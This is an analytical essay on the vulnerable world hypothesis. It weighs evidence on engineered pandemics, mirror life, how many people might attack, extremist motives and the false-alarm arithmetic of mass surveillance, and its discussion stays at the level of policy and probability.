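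So the argument from chance covers only hazards that could easily have arisen naturally. Bostrom makes a similar concession about his "worse global warming" example. Carbon dioxide levels were about ten times higher in the Cambrian period than they are now, so if the climate had been that sensitive to carbon dioxide, complex life would probably not have evolved. He suggests a synthetic compound as a better example, because the planet has never been exposed to it.

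A civilization could live with a recipe for ruin without suspecting it. Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin layer of inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one, and the idea of burning the desert would seem absurd to them. Once they understand enough chemistry, however, anyone can make a little oxygen and an intense spark and set the sand alight. Magnesium burns so hot that it breaks down the carbon dioxide around it, which supplies more oxygen, and the fire spreads from grain to grain across the desert.

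Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The argument from chance also seems to apply to the planet, since lightning or a meteor might have lit the sand long before anyone evolved there. But the example is coherent, which is enough to make the inhabitants' confidence look unfounded. It gives no estimate of how likely it is that people on Earth are in the same position.

Nielsen also makes a point in a footnote that supports the optimist. If the space of possible technologies is that large, most of them will never be discovered, however clever the searchers are. A recipe for ruin could therefore be physically possible but never discovered, and Bostrom's hypothesis requires that people find it.

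### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Nielsen concludes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers every technology that people might ever develop, which is far more than anyone could examine. Inventing a cheap device that wiped out humanity would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it would not show that the outcome had been near-inevitable. No number of safe inventions could refute the vulnerable world hypothesis, because the next invention might still be a black ball.

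He adds that how dangerous a technology is depends on the conditions around it. Fire is a much smaller threat in a city with fire engines, building codes and flame-resistant materials, and how far a pathogen spreads depends on which antibodies people already have. The hypothesis is therefore about whether humanity will pass through a combination of technologies and institutions in which catastrophe is almost certain, and people who agree on all the physics could still disagree about that.

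The hypothesis still has content, because people can find it more or less plausible as they learn more. Nielsen thinks fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should count in its favor, since hardly anyone could have predicted them from first principles. But a claim that no experience could refute is a weak basis for a policy such as universal surveillance. A specific technology that scientists can assess is better evidence, and the leading candidates are in biology.

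### Engineered pandemics

Natural diseases give a baseline for how destructive a contagious pathogen can be. *Exaggerating the risks*, a skeptical series of essays about existential risk, examines the philosopher Toby Ord's case that biology could threaten humanity's survival. Ord accepts that the risk of extinction from natural causes is at most 0.1 percent per century, because humans and similar species have lasted so long. The series adds that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of a mammal driven extinct by disease, a rat on remote Christmas Island.

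This is good evidence against extinction from a natural pandemic, but much weaker evidence against devastation. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population, so a toll of 15 percent has a precedent. The fossil record also covers only pathogens that evolved. Evolution favors microbes that spread, whether or not they kill, whereas a person designing a weapon could aim for both spread and lethality. The optimist can reply that designers have made far fewer attempts than evolution at producing something that spreads among people, and cannot easily test the result.

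The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) estimates the likelihood of natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics separately. It distinguishes a "Wildfire" pandemic, which spreads fast and is deadly enough to keep essential workers at home, from a "Stealth" pandemic, which infects a large part of the population before anyone notices. A Wildfire pandemic could kill the 15 percent of humanity in Bostrom's definition even if the disease itself killed fewer. If the people who run power stations and deliver food stopped going to work, many of the deaths could come from hunger and disorder.

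Public estimates of these risks are limited, partly on purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters in 2022. Bridget Williams and the institute explain that it left one biological question out of the main tournament because the discussion might spread dangerous ideas. It asked about catastrophe from engineered pathogens only in a separate survey. This caution is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. The public evidence supports the view that engineered pandemics could be worse than natural ones, but it does not establish that a small group could easily make one. How much AI assistance changes this is a further question.

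### A bet on a million casualties

In 2017 Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. He argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he was worried about "individual weirdos" as well as terrorist groups.

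Covid-19 then easily passed a million deaths within six months. In the New Statesman piece *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees (2021) was already discussing whether it was time to name a winner. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) explains that both men agreed Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory, and that the early consensus for an animal origin was not convincing enough to settle the matter. They eventually adopted a criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus, under which Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

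In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley, who argues for a laboratory origin, checked the list and found that none of the agencies had done so. He and Pinker both expected Pinker to win. There is no sign that two agencies changed their position in the few remaining weeks, so Pinker wins the bet on the agreed terms. But Pinker stresses that winning does not resolve the scientific question. He told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had come to favor one.

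Whether the virus escaped from a laboratory matters much less to the vulnerable world hypothesis than one might think from the publicity. A million casualties is less than a thousandth of the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition. If it did escape, professional scientists at a state institute released it by accident, and Rees's "weirdos" were not involved. That would be a strong argument for better laboratory safety, but it would not show that mass destruction has become easy for individuals.

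### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in Science (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argue that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. Some of them had hoped for years to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most were at first skeptical that the risk was serious.

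Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, which detect and destroy bacteria through molecules that fit together. A mirror molecule fits badly, like a left hand in a right-handed glove. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. The same could happen in animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses and many of the microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could still feed, because some nutrients have no handedness. The researchers say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

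Mirror life is also a real example of Nielsen's point about directed search, because only someone who understood the chemistry could make it. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so the absence of mirror bacteria over billions of years is no evidence that they would be harmless.

Building a mirror bacterium would be difficult, however. No laboratory has yet assembled even an ordinary bacterium from nonliving parts, and scientists cannot make mirror versions of all the components. James Smith, a co-author who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to discuss the risks, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people estimate the cost at between $500 million and $1 billion. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organization RAND in November, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that mirror bacteria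 are ten to thirty years away.

At that price, mirror life is not a Type-1 vulnerability. It would more likely begin as Type-0, created by well-funded scientists who thought their safeguards were good enough, or as a state program. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) lists the likely motives as disbelief in the danger, confidence in controlling it, and the hope of a usable weapon. The threat from individuals would come afterwards. Scientists could make the first mirror bacterium dependent on nutrients found only in the laboratory, but according to a Think Global Health article by two scientists who co-wrote the Science paper, removing such safeguards would take only moderate training in molecular biology. This resembles Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", except that someone else would first have to create the bacterium.

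Experts disagree about how bad mirror life would be. At a September 2025 workshop requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, speakers said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of the meeting, lists basic open questions, such as whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments and how quickly an immune system would respond. One participant thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. By contrast, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, excerpted by United Nations University, describes the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", although it considers individual mirror molecules low-risk.

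Even if the pessimists are right about the biology, the response so far counts against the picture of humanity drawing technologies blindly from an urn. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists first raised the danger in 1992. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life without convincing proof of safety. Ireland reports that no group is known to be working toward it, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. This restraint is impressive, but it has been fairly easy, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium yet. The same UN board warned that progress on the components could lower the cost and enable a wider range of people to try.

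### Do defenses catch up?

A dangerous technology creates a lasting vulnerability only if defenses fail to catch up. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth in investment helps the attacker while both sides are spending little, and helps the defender once both are spending a lot. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

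A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *q*. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found and fixed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*). If both sides search little and *q* is 1 percent, about one flaw is usable. The number rises to 25 when *q* is 50 percent, then falls back to about one at 99 percent, because the defender has fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. Similarly, in an invasion, adding troops to both sides at first gives the attacker more places to break through, because a few defenders cannot cover a long border. This changes once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line.

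If this pattern held for every technology, a period of vulnerability would end once both sides had invested enough. But software is an unusually favorable case. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a company can copy a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Adamala and colleagues think that antibiotics and resistant crops could protect only some people and places from mirror bacteria, because nobody could deploy them across all the world's ecosystems. Spending on defense has also not produced a way for a city to withstand a nuclear explosion.

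The model also leaves out what it would take to reach the safe end of the curve. Even at 99 percent, the attacker in the software example has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one usable flaw. A bank that can restore its records may be able to tolerate that risk, but it would be unacceptable if each flaw let someone release a pathogen that kills billions.

### Failure without an attacker

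David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, describes a different route to disaster in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020). He argues that technological development may make civilization more fragile as well as more powerful, because its systems become so complex and interdependent that a failure in one brings down others. Such a collapse requires neither an apocalyptic residual nor any single black-ball invention. Manheim presents fragile worlds as a subclass of Bostrom's vulnerable ones, though his explanation of the danger competes with the one based on weapons that are easy to make.

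Ordinary commercial pressure can produce this kind of fragility. A company that keeps large stocks and spare capacity has higher costs than a rival that does not, so each firm has a reason to cut them. In normal times these cuts make the whole economy richer. But if electricity, payments and food deliveries depend on each other, a long power cut can stop the payments and deliveries that repair crews need to restore the power. If those systems stayed down for months, most people in rich countries could no longer feed themselves.

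The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed too. Local failures do cascade, as in large blackouts. But trade and communications also let unaffected regions send help, and no modern cascade has come close to halving world GDP for a decade. If Manheim is right, the useful precautions are spare capacity, stockpiles and systems that can run independently of each other. Monitoring individuals would do little, because people would have made the system fragile through their ordinary work.

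## How many people would use such a technology?

Monitoring individuals can prevent a catastrophe only if some individual would otherwise cause one. Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, perhaps out of hatred, for revenge or ransom, or because of a delusion. Given the law of large numbers, he argues, it almost follows that hundreds of people would each destroy a city if it were easy.

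By the law of large numbers, the share of a large population who do something will be close to the chance that any one of them does it. The law does not determine what that chance is, and the number of attackers depends heavily on it. If one person in a million would attack, the world has thousands of attackers. If the chance is one in a trillion, the probability that the world has even one attacker is below 1 percent.

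### The chance of at least one attack

Suppose that *n* people can carry out an attack, and each has an independent probability *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them acts that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, the chance is just under 10 percent with 100,000 people, about 63 percent with a million, and above 99.9 percent with ten million.

The yearly risk of an attack depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of attackers per year. An attack is nearly certain if that number is well above one, and the risk is roughly equal to the number if it is far below one.

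The formula assumes that people decide independently, that *p* is constant, and that every attempt succeeds. All three assumptions are false, and they do not all bias the result in the same direction.

Terrorists imitate each other, and Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, notes that terrorism tends to come in waves. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) gives the example of jihadist attacks in the West, which rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Suppose that a million capable people still produce one attacker a year on average, but that the attackers come in groups of about ten, in random years about once a decade. The chance of an attack in any given year then falls from 63 percent to 10 percent. If a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, this clustering makes the world safer. If each attacker destroys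 one city, it may make things worse, because ten ruined cities in one year are harder to cope with than one a year for ten years. Bostrom expects similar clustering with easy nukes, since after the first attack everyone would know that a person could do such a thing.

No one knows what *p* is, either. Suppose researchers think it equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The average is about five in a million, and putting that into the formula for a million capable people gives a yearly risk of 99 percent. The correct risk is about 50 percent, because an attack is almost certain if *p* has the higher value and very unlikely if it has the lower one. A few years without an attack would be strong evidence for the lower value.

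People also differ in how likely they are to attack, which slightly raises the risk for a given average. The effect is tiny while everyone's probability is small, but some people may learn the skill because they want to attack. The physician John Sotos (2017) points out in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that a single qualified person who is certain to act makes the catastrophe certain, however peaceful everyone else is. Multiplying the number of biologists by the average person's likelihood of attacking would miss such a person.

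Finally, most attempts at something difficult fail. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the yearly risk with a million capable people drops from 63 percent to 1 percent, and with ten million people, it is about 10 percent. Police who intercept attackers lower the success rate further. But failures can have a common cause. If attackers fail because the published recipe contains a mistake, a thousand more attackers with the same recipe add little danger until somebody corrects the mistake.

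### What would halving the number of attackers achieve?

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 to 10 percent. This estimate comes from a different calculation, in which the main unknown is how many attackers it takes to devastate civilization. If the probability is spread evenly over *D* orders of magnitude of that number, halving the residual removes about 0.30/*D* of the risk. Even cutting the residual by 90 percent would remove only 1/*D* of the risk, which is a third if *D* is 3 and a sixth if *D* is 6.

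This calculation assumes that everyone in the residual will attack, so the only question is whether there are enough of them. That assumption makes sense for a weapon anyone can build from household materials. When few people can build the weapon, there may be no attack at all, and changing people's motives reduces the risk by a much larger proportion. Suppose one attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten attackers are expected each year, halving their number lowers the yearly risk only from 99.995 percent to 99.3 percent. If one is expected each year, it lowers the risk from 63 percent to 39 percent. If one is expected each century, it halves the yearly risk, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

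Bostrom's 5 to 10 percent is therefore too pessimistic for a technology that takes rare skills. He acknowledges that perhaps only people who work in a certain kind of laboratory could use it for the first few years after its discovery, and he thinks screening applicants for those jobs more closely could then make a real difference.

### Estimates for engineered pathogens

Sotos extends the same formula over time. If *E* people or groups can end civilization and each has a yearly probability *P* of doing so, the chance that civilization survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). The median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, and the average is less than 1/(*E* × *P*).

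To gauge *E*, Sotos searched the biomedical database PubMed for papers on "genetic techniques" published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He does not think all these people could engineer a pathogen today, but he thinks a few innovations could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. If *P* were one in ten million, the risk of collapse would then reach 1 percent after ten years and 50 percent after about 700. If *E* included all 180,000 regular authors, the median survival time would be 39 years with the same *P*, or about 3,900 years with a *P* of one in a billion.

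Sotos has only loose proxy data for *E* and none for *P*. A hundredfold change in *P* changes the answer a hundredfold, so his conclusion that civilization has decades to centuries left follows mostly from the values he chose. He also assumes that the weapon never fails when used.

He proposes that the model explains why astronomers have found no other civilizations. After 80 times the median survival time, only one civilization in 10^24 would be left, and 10^24 is roughly the number of stars in the visible universe. He adds that allowing *P* to vary would only make survival less likely. That is true if *P* varies among people within a civilization, but false if it varies between civilizations, because the most peaceful ones would last far longer than the average *P* implies.

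Sotos generalized a 2013 model by J. Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. In that model, the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000. But the same inputs imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, so the death toll would pass Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent within hours. Humanity presumably lasts so long in the model only because each epidemic leaves fewer people to start the next one.

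Righetti, in a more detailed set of estimates, calculates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus and overcome practical obstacles such as detection by the police, before any further help from AI. He estimates that each year about 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would make a serious attempt, and about 0.03 per million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Across all groups, he puts the chance that at least one capable person attacks at about 1 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 8 percent, and the chance of an attack that causes an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year. His central estimate for such an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, about a five-hundredth of Bostrom's threshold.

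Righetti's rates look much lower than Bostrom's figure of more than one person in a million because they measure attempts per year rather than the share of people who would act. If one person in a million would act at some point over thirty years, the yearly rate is about 0.03 per million, which is Righetti's figure for science graduates. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt is 3 percent a year if a million people are capable, 26 percent if ten million are, and 95 percent if a hundred million are. Bostrom and Righetti do not disagree much about how likely people are to act, and most of the difference in risk comes from how many people a technology would empower.

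Righetti's evidence about motive is thin, as he acknowledges. He searched the historical record for people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they had been able to make one, and found about two with suitable degrees in thirty years. He also judged such attacks to be at least ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial murder, pilot suicides or attempts to assassinate American presidents. When he surveyed experts and skilled forecasters about science graduates, their answers ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

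### Many weak actors or a few strong ones?

Counting everyone who might attack is misleading if most of them have almost no chance of success. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model an attack as a chain of steps from intention to a biological event. They assume that a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak, and that more powerful actors are more likely to complete each step. In their model, a powerful actor is likely to be behind an event, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

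A simplified version shows how fast this happens. Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of passing any given step, and ten strong actors each have a 90 percent chance. With one step, 100,000 weak actors and nine strong ones succeed on average. With five steps, the averages are ten and six. With ten steps, three or four strong actors still succeed on average, but the chance that even one weak actor does is about one in ten thousand.

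The case for watching everybody is therefore strongest for weapons that take very few steps. For other weapons, the main danger comes from governments and well-funded groups, and a government is unlikely to arrest its own weapons scientists. For example, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how the Soviet Union developed more virulent and treatment-resistant agents, and how Japan used plague to start an epidemic in China during the Second World War. Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since warned that a focus on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined", as Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

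Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, goes further and argues that the need for testing rules out weak actors altogether. How a new organism spreads depends mostly on its hosts and surroundings, so nobody can work it out from the design. The developer would have to test it under realistic conditions, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Sandberg and Nelson's model also favors powerful actors, and they too found that the hardest step limits everybody, but Montague reads them as finding that weak actors are the main danger and presents his argument as a correction.

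Montague's argument is fairly convincing for novel organisms, though he gives no measurements to support his estimate that testing is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. It is weaker for known pathogens, since their effects are already known from natural outbreaks. He replies that doctors would recognize a known disease and often have vaccines for it, so governments could respond much faster.

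### People who want to destroy the world

A weapon that is easy to obtain does no harm if nobody wants to use it. The philosopher Émile Torres illustrates this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) with two imaginary worlds. In the first, nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapon, while in the second, a quarter of the population can use a single such weapon. The second world would still be more dangerous if its people were violent and those of the first were peaceful.

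Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later sorted such people by four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. These goals are largely independent of motive, so two people may want extinction for different reasons.

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe three ideologies that could supply the motive:

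- *Cathartic utopianism* is the belief that a corrupt world has to be destroyed to make way for a better one.
- *Extreme environmentalism* holds that humanity, or at least civilization, has to go so that the rest of nature can flourish. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would eliminate human beings and no other species.
- *Strong negative utilitarianism* is the view that minimizing suffering is what matters, from which someone might conclude that ending all life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it as its program.

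An attacker's goal affects which weapons are useful to them. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, and so had no use for a weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable. More generally, fewer people would probably be willing to use a more destructive weapon, because its use would serve fewer goals. This weakens the argument that a more destructive technology needs fewer attackers, since fewer may also be available.

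### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group with both apocalyptic aims and considerable means. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the sect had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win election to the Japanese parliament, Aum turned to violence. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that it even sought a device for causing earthquakes. Its members tried and failed several times to make biological weapons, then switched to sarin, a nerve gas, which they used to kill thirteen people and injure thousands in the Tokyo subway.

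Al-Qaeda had less interest in ending the world. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists toward weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as chemical weapons and anthrax. A contagious disease would also have killed the people they claimed to be fighting for. Al-Qaeda's leaders hesitated over the plan to use several aircraft on September 11, 2001, because of its scale and complexity.

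Al-Qaeda could have aimed easily made nuclear weapons at its enemies, so its record supports Bostrom's premise that some people would use a weapon of that kind. Only Aum Shinrikyo clearly had a motive for causing a pandemic that would kill billions.

### Skill, patience and means

Skeptics reply that the people who want mass destruction are rarely able to cause it. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that, among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to end the world, but they find that ambition has vastly exceeded capability so far. A lone individual can hold any belief, however strange, but will struggle to do all the work. A group can divide the work, but few ideologies can persuade several competent people to want such destruction. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

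Would-be attackers also tend to give up. Righetti used case studies of terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters to estimate how long they persist. Of those who put in at least one month of work, he thinks about a third would still be trying after three months, 8 percent after a year and 4 percent after two years. As a rough check, he compared these figures with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Attackers have easier alternatives too, such as guns and explosives.

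On the other hand, someone able and determined enough to make a virus, which is the hardest step, is also more likely than average to manage the rest of the plan. Righetti therefore adjusts the later success rates upward, because multiplying the average rates for every step would underestimate the danger.

All of this is good evidence that few people could carry out such an attack today. It is much weaker evidence about Bostrom's scenario, because a Type-1 weapon is by definition easy to use. If someone could build a bomb in an afternoon, patience and training would hardly matter. Airline pilots are a better comparison, because they already have an easy way to kill many people at once. Employers screen them, yet in 2015 Andreas Lubitz deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner and killed the 149 other people on board. Such cases are very rare, but they show that screening does not reduce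 *p* to zero, at least for killings on that scale.

### Does oppression create attackers?

Surveillance might change the size of the residual, which has so far been taken as given. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During the Cultural Revolution, Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities then send her to a labor brigade. While working at a military base, she receives a message from another planet that urges humanity to stay silent. By then she despises human beings, so she replies and invites an invasion.

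Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slowly turns into totalitarian rule, totalitarian rule radicalizes more people, and this radicalization makes the world more vulnerable and seems to justify more surveillance. He therefore recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their victims and followers.

The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence is mostly the novel, along with general studies of totalitarianism by writers such as Hannah Arendt. The novel also contains a counterexample in Ye's main ally, an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of his ecological beliefs. Many of the real cases do not fit either. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, and RISE and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, emerged in the United States. These examples may be unrepresentative, since a totalitarian state can crush such groups early and keep them out of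 the news.

Research on ordinary terrorism partly supports him. Alberto Abadie's *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (2006) compared countries and found that those with intermediate political freedom were more prone to terrorism than either free or highly authoritarian ones. If that pattern is causal, a free country that became somewhat more repressive might see more attacks, while totalitarian control might suppress them. But Abadie studied terrorism of every kind, and people who commit it for a political cause may have little in common with people who want to kill everyone.

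Even if Ćirković is right, the vicious circle looks mild on Bostrom's logarithmic assumption, because doubling the residual would add only about as much risk as halving it removes. Deradicalization looks weak for the same reason. But when attackers are rare and one is enough to cause a catastrophe, doubling their number doubles the risk. Even then, a surveillance system that stopped nine attackers in ten would reduce the number of successful attacks unless it made the residual at least ten times as large.

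## Could surveillance catch an attacker in time?

Police can stop an attack only if they notice the preparations, recognize their purpose and arrive before the weapon is ready. Bostrom writes that whether they could do so depends on how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the actions are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from behavior that nobody wants to prohibit. He poses these as questions and does not answer them for particular weapons.

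Suppose the bomb in the easy-nukes story takes an afternoon to build. The police would have less time than that to stop it, because gathering glass, metal and a battery looks innocent and only the final assembly is suspicious. Software given the design could probably recognize the distinctive arrangement of the parts. But if the assembly takes ten minutes, an officer needs two minutes to review the video and a patrol car needs fifteen to arrive, the police will be too late to save the city even though the system correctly identified the bomber.

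Time is less of a problem with an engineered pathogen. The attack in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario takes a year of work, which would give the police time to notice the plotters. But on video, someone growing a dangerous virus looks much like someone growing a harmless one. They differ in the virus's genetic sequence, which might appear on a screen or in an order to a supplier, and in their purpose, which surveillance might not reveal at all.

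Software is unlikely to make up for this by reading intentions from people's faces or heartbeats. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), an expert committee's study of US counterterrorism programs, found that the scientific evidence linking behavior and physiology to mental states was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and nonexistent for terrorist intent. Cameras and software are much better now, but clearer images of a face help only if the face shows intent. A monitoring system would have to rely mostly on signs of capability, such as materials, equipment and training, which many people have for lawful reasons.

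### Eight million false alarms

Even a very accurate surveillance system produces mostly false alarms when its targets are extremely rare. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, or one in a million, are plotting an attack, and that a system detects 99.9 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It finds 7,992 plotters and misses 8. It also flags about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter.

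The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of plotters in the population, *s* is the share of plotters that the system detects, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. Here the chance is 0.1 percent. Detecting every plotter would barely change it, because nearly everyone flagged is innocent. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would agree to jail a hundred innocent people per plotter, but the system would have to cut its false alarms tenfold to reach even that ratio.

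Clearing 8 million people may be feasible with enough time. If each case takes an investigator one day, about 36,000 investigators could finish in a working year, but finishing in a single day would take 8 million. One day is a low estimate for a serious suspect. In 2009 the FBI had more than a hundred agents from its Denver office working on one man who planned to bomb the New York subway.

Whether eight misses are tolerable depends on the weapon. If each of the eight attackers destroys a city and kills a million people, 8 million people die. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it is less than 1 percent of the 1.2 billion deaths needed to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. Without the system, there would have been 8,000 such attackers. If each attacker can release a pathogen that kills billions, the system has achieved almost nothing, since one release is enough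 to cause devastation. To keep the chance of a miss below 1 percent, the system would have to miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000.

Surveillance looks more promising in the pathogen case if very few people have the skill. With only eight capable plotters in the world, a system that misses one in a thousand has a 99.2 percent chance of catching them all. But it still flags 8 million innocent people, now a million for each plotter.

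In practice, investigators would screen in stages, sending the people flagged by one check on to another. The table shows what would happen if every check were as accurate as the system above and errors in one check were independent of errors in the others.

| Rule for flagging a person | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 8 | 8,000,000 |
| Two checks, and both must flag | 16 | 8,000 |
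| Three checks, and all must flag | 24 | 8 |
| Two checks, and either may flag | 0.008 | 16,000,000 |

Requiring two checks to agree removes nearly all the false alarms and misses only eight more plotters, which is an excellent tradeoff for city-scale weapons. For a pandemic agent, the last rule is safer, though it doubles the number of innocent people under suspicion.

The weak point is the assumption that the checks make independent errors. A microbiologist who sets off the first check because she handles pathogens will probably set off the second for the same reason. If a tenth of the 8 million people look suspicious for lasting reasons like this, about 800,000 will remain flagged after any number of automatic checks, and someone will have to go and talk to them. Successive checks may also miss a plotter for the same reason, in which case a second check adds little.

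Watching people every day gives the system more chances to notice a plotter, if the preparations take long enough. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of noticing a plotter on any given day. A plotter who needs thirty days has a 0.12 percent chance (0.8^30) of escaping notice, so about ten of the 8,000 get through. One who needs three days has a 51 percent chance.

False alarms also accumulate. If the system wrongly flags a random 0.1 percent of people each day, it will flag 31 percent of humanity at least once within a year. The police could act only on people flagged on at least three days out of thirty. They would then miss about 350 of the slow plotters and act on about 32,000 innocent people a month. This is a reasonable compromise if the weapon takes a month to make, but waiting for repeated flags would be useless against someone who needed only an afternoon.

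### What has mass surveillance caught?

After the September 11 attacks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. The records contained the numbers, dates and durations of calls but not what people said. Analysts started from a number with a suspected link to terrorism, then traced its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in 2013, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined it with access to classified files.

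The board's chairman told Congress that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation or directly contributed to the discovery of an unknown plot (Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*). In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of the analysis.

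Targeted surveillance worked better against the subway plot. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, emailed the courier for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI soon had Zazi under round-the-clock surveillance and followed him to New York. He gave up after investigators questioned an acquaintance, who told him about their inquiries. The bulk telephone records played no part in stopping him. Given the same warning, a plotter with an easier weapon might have attacked at once.

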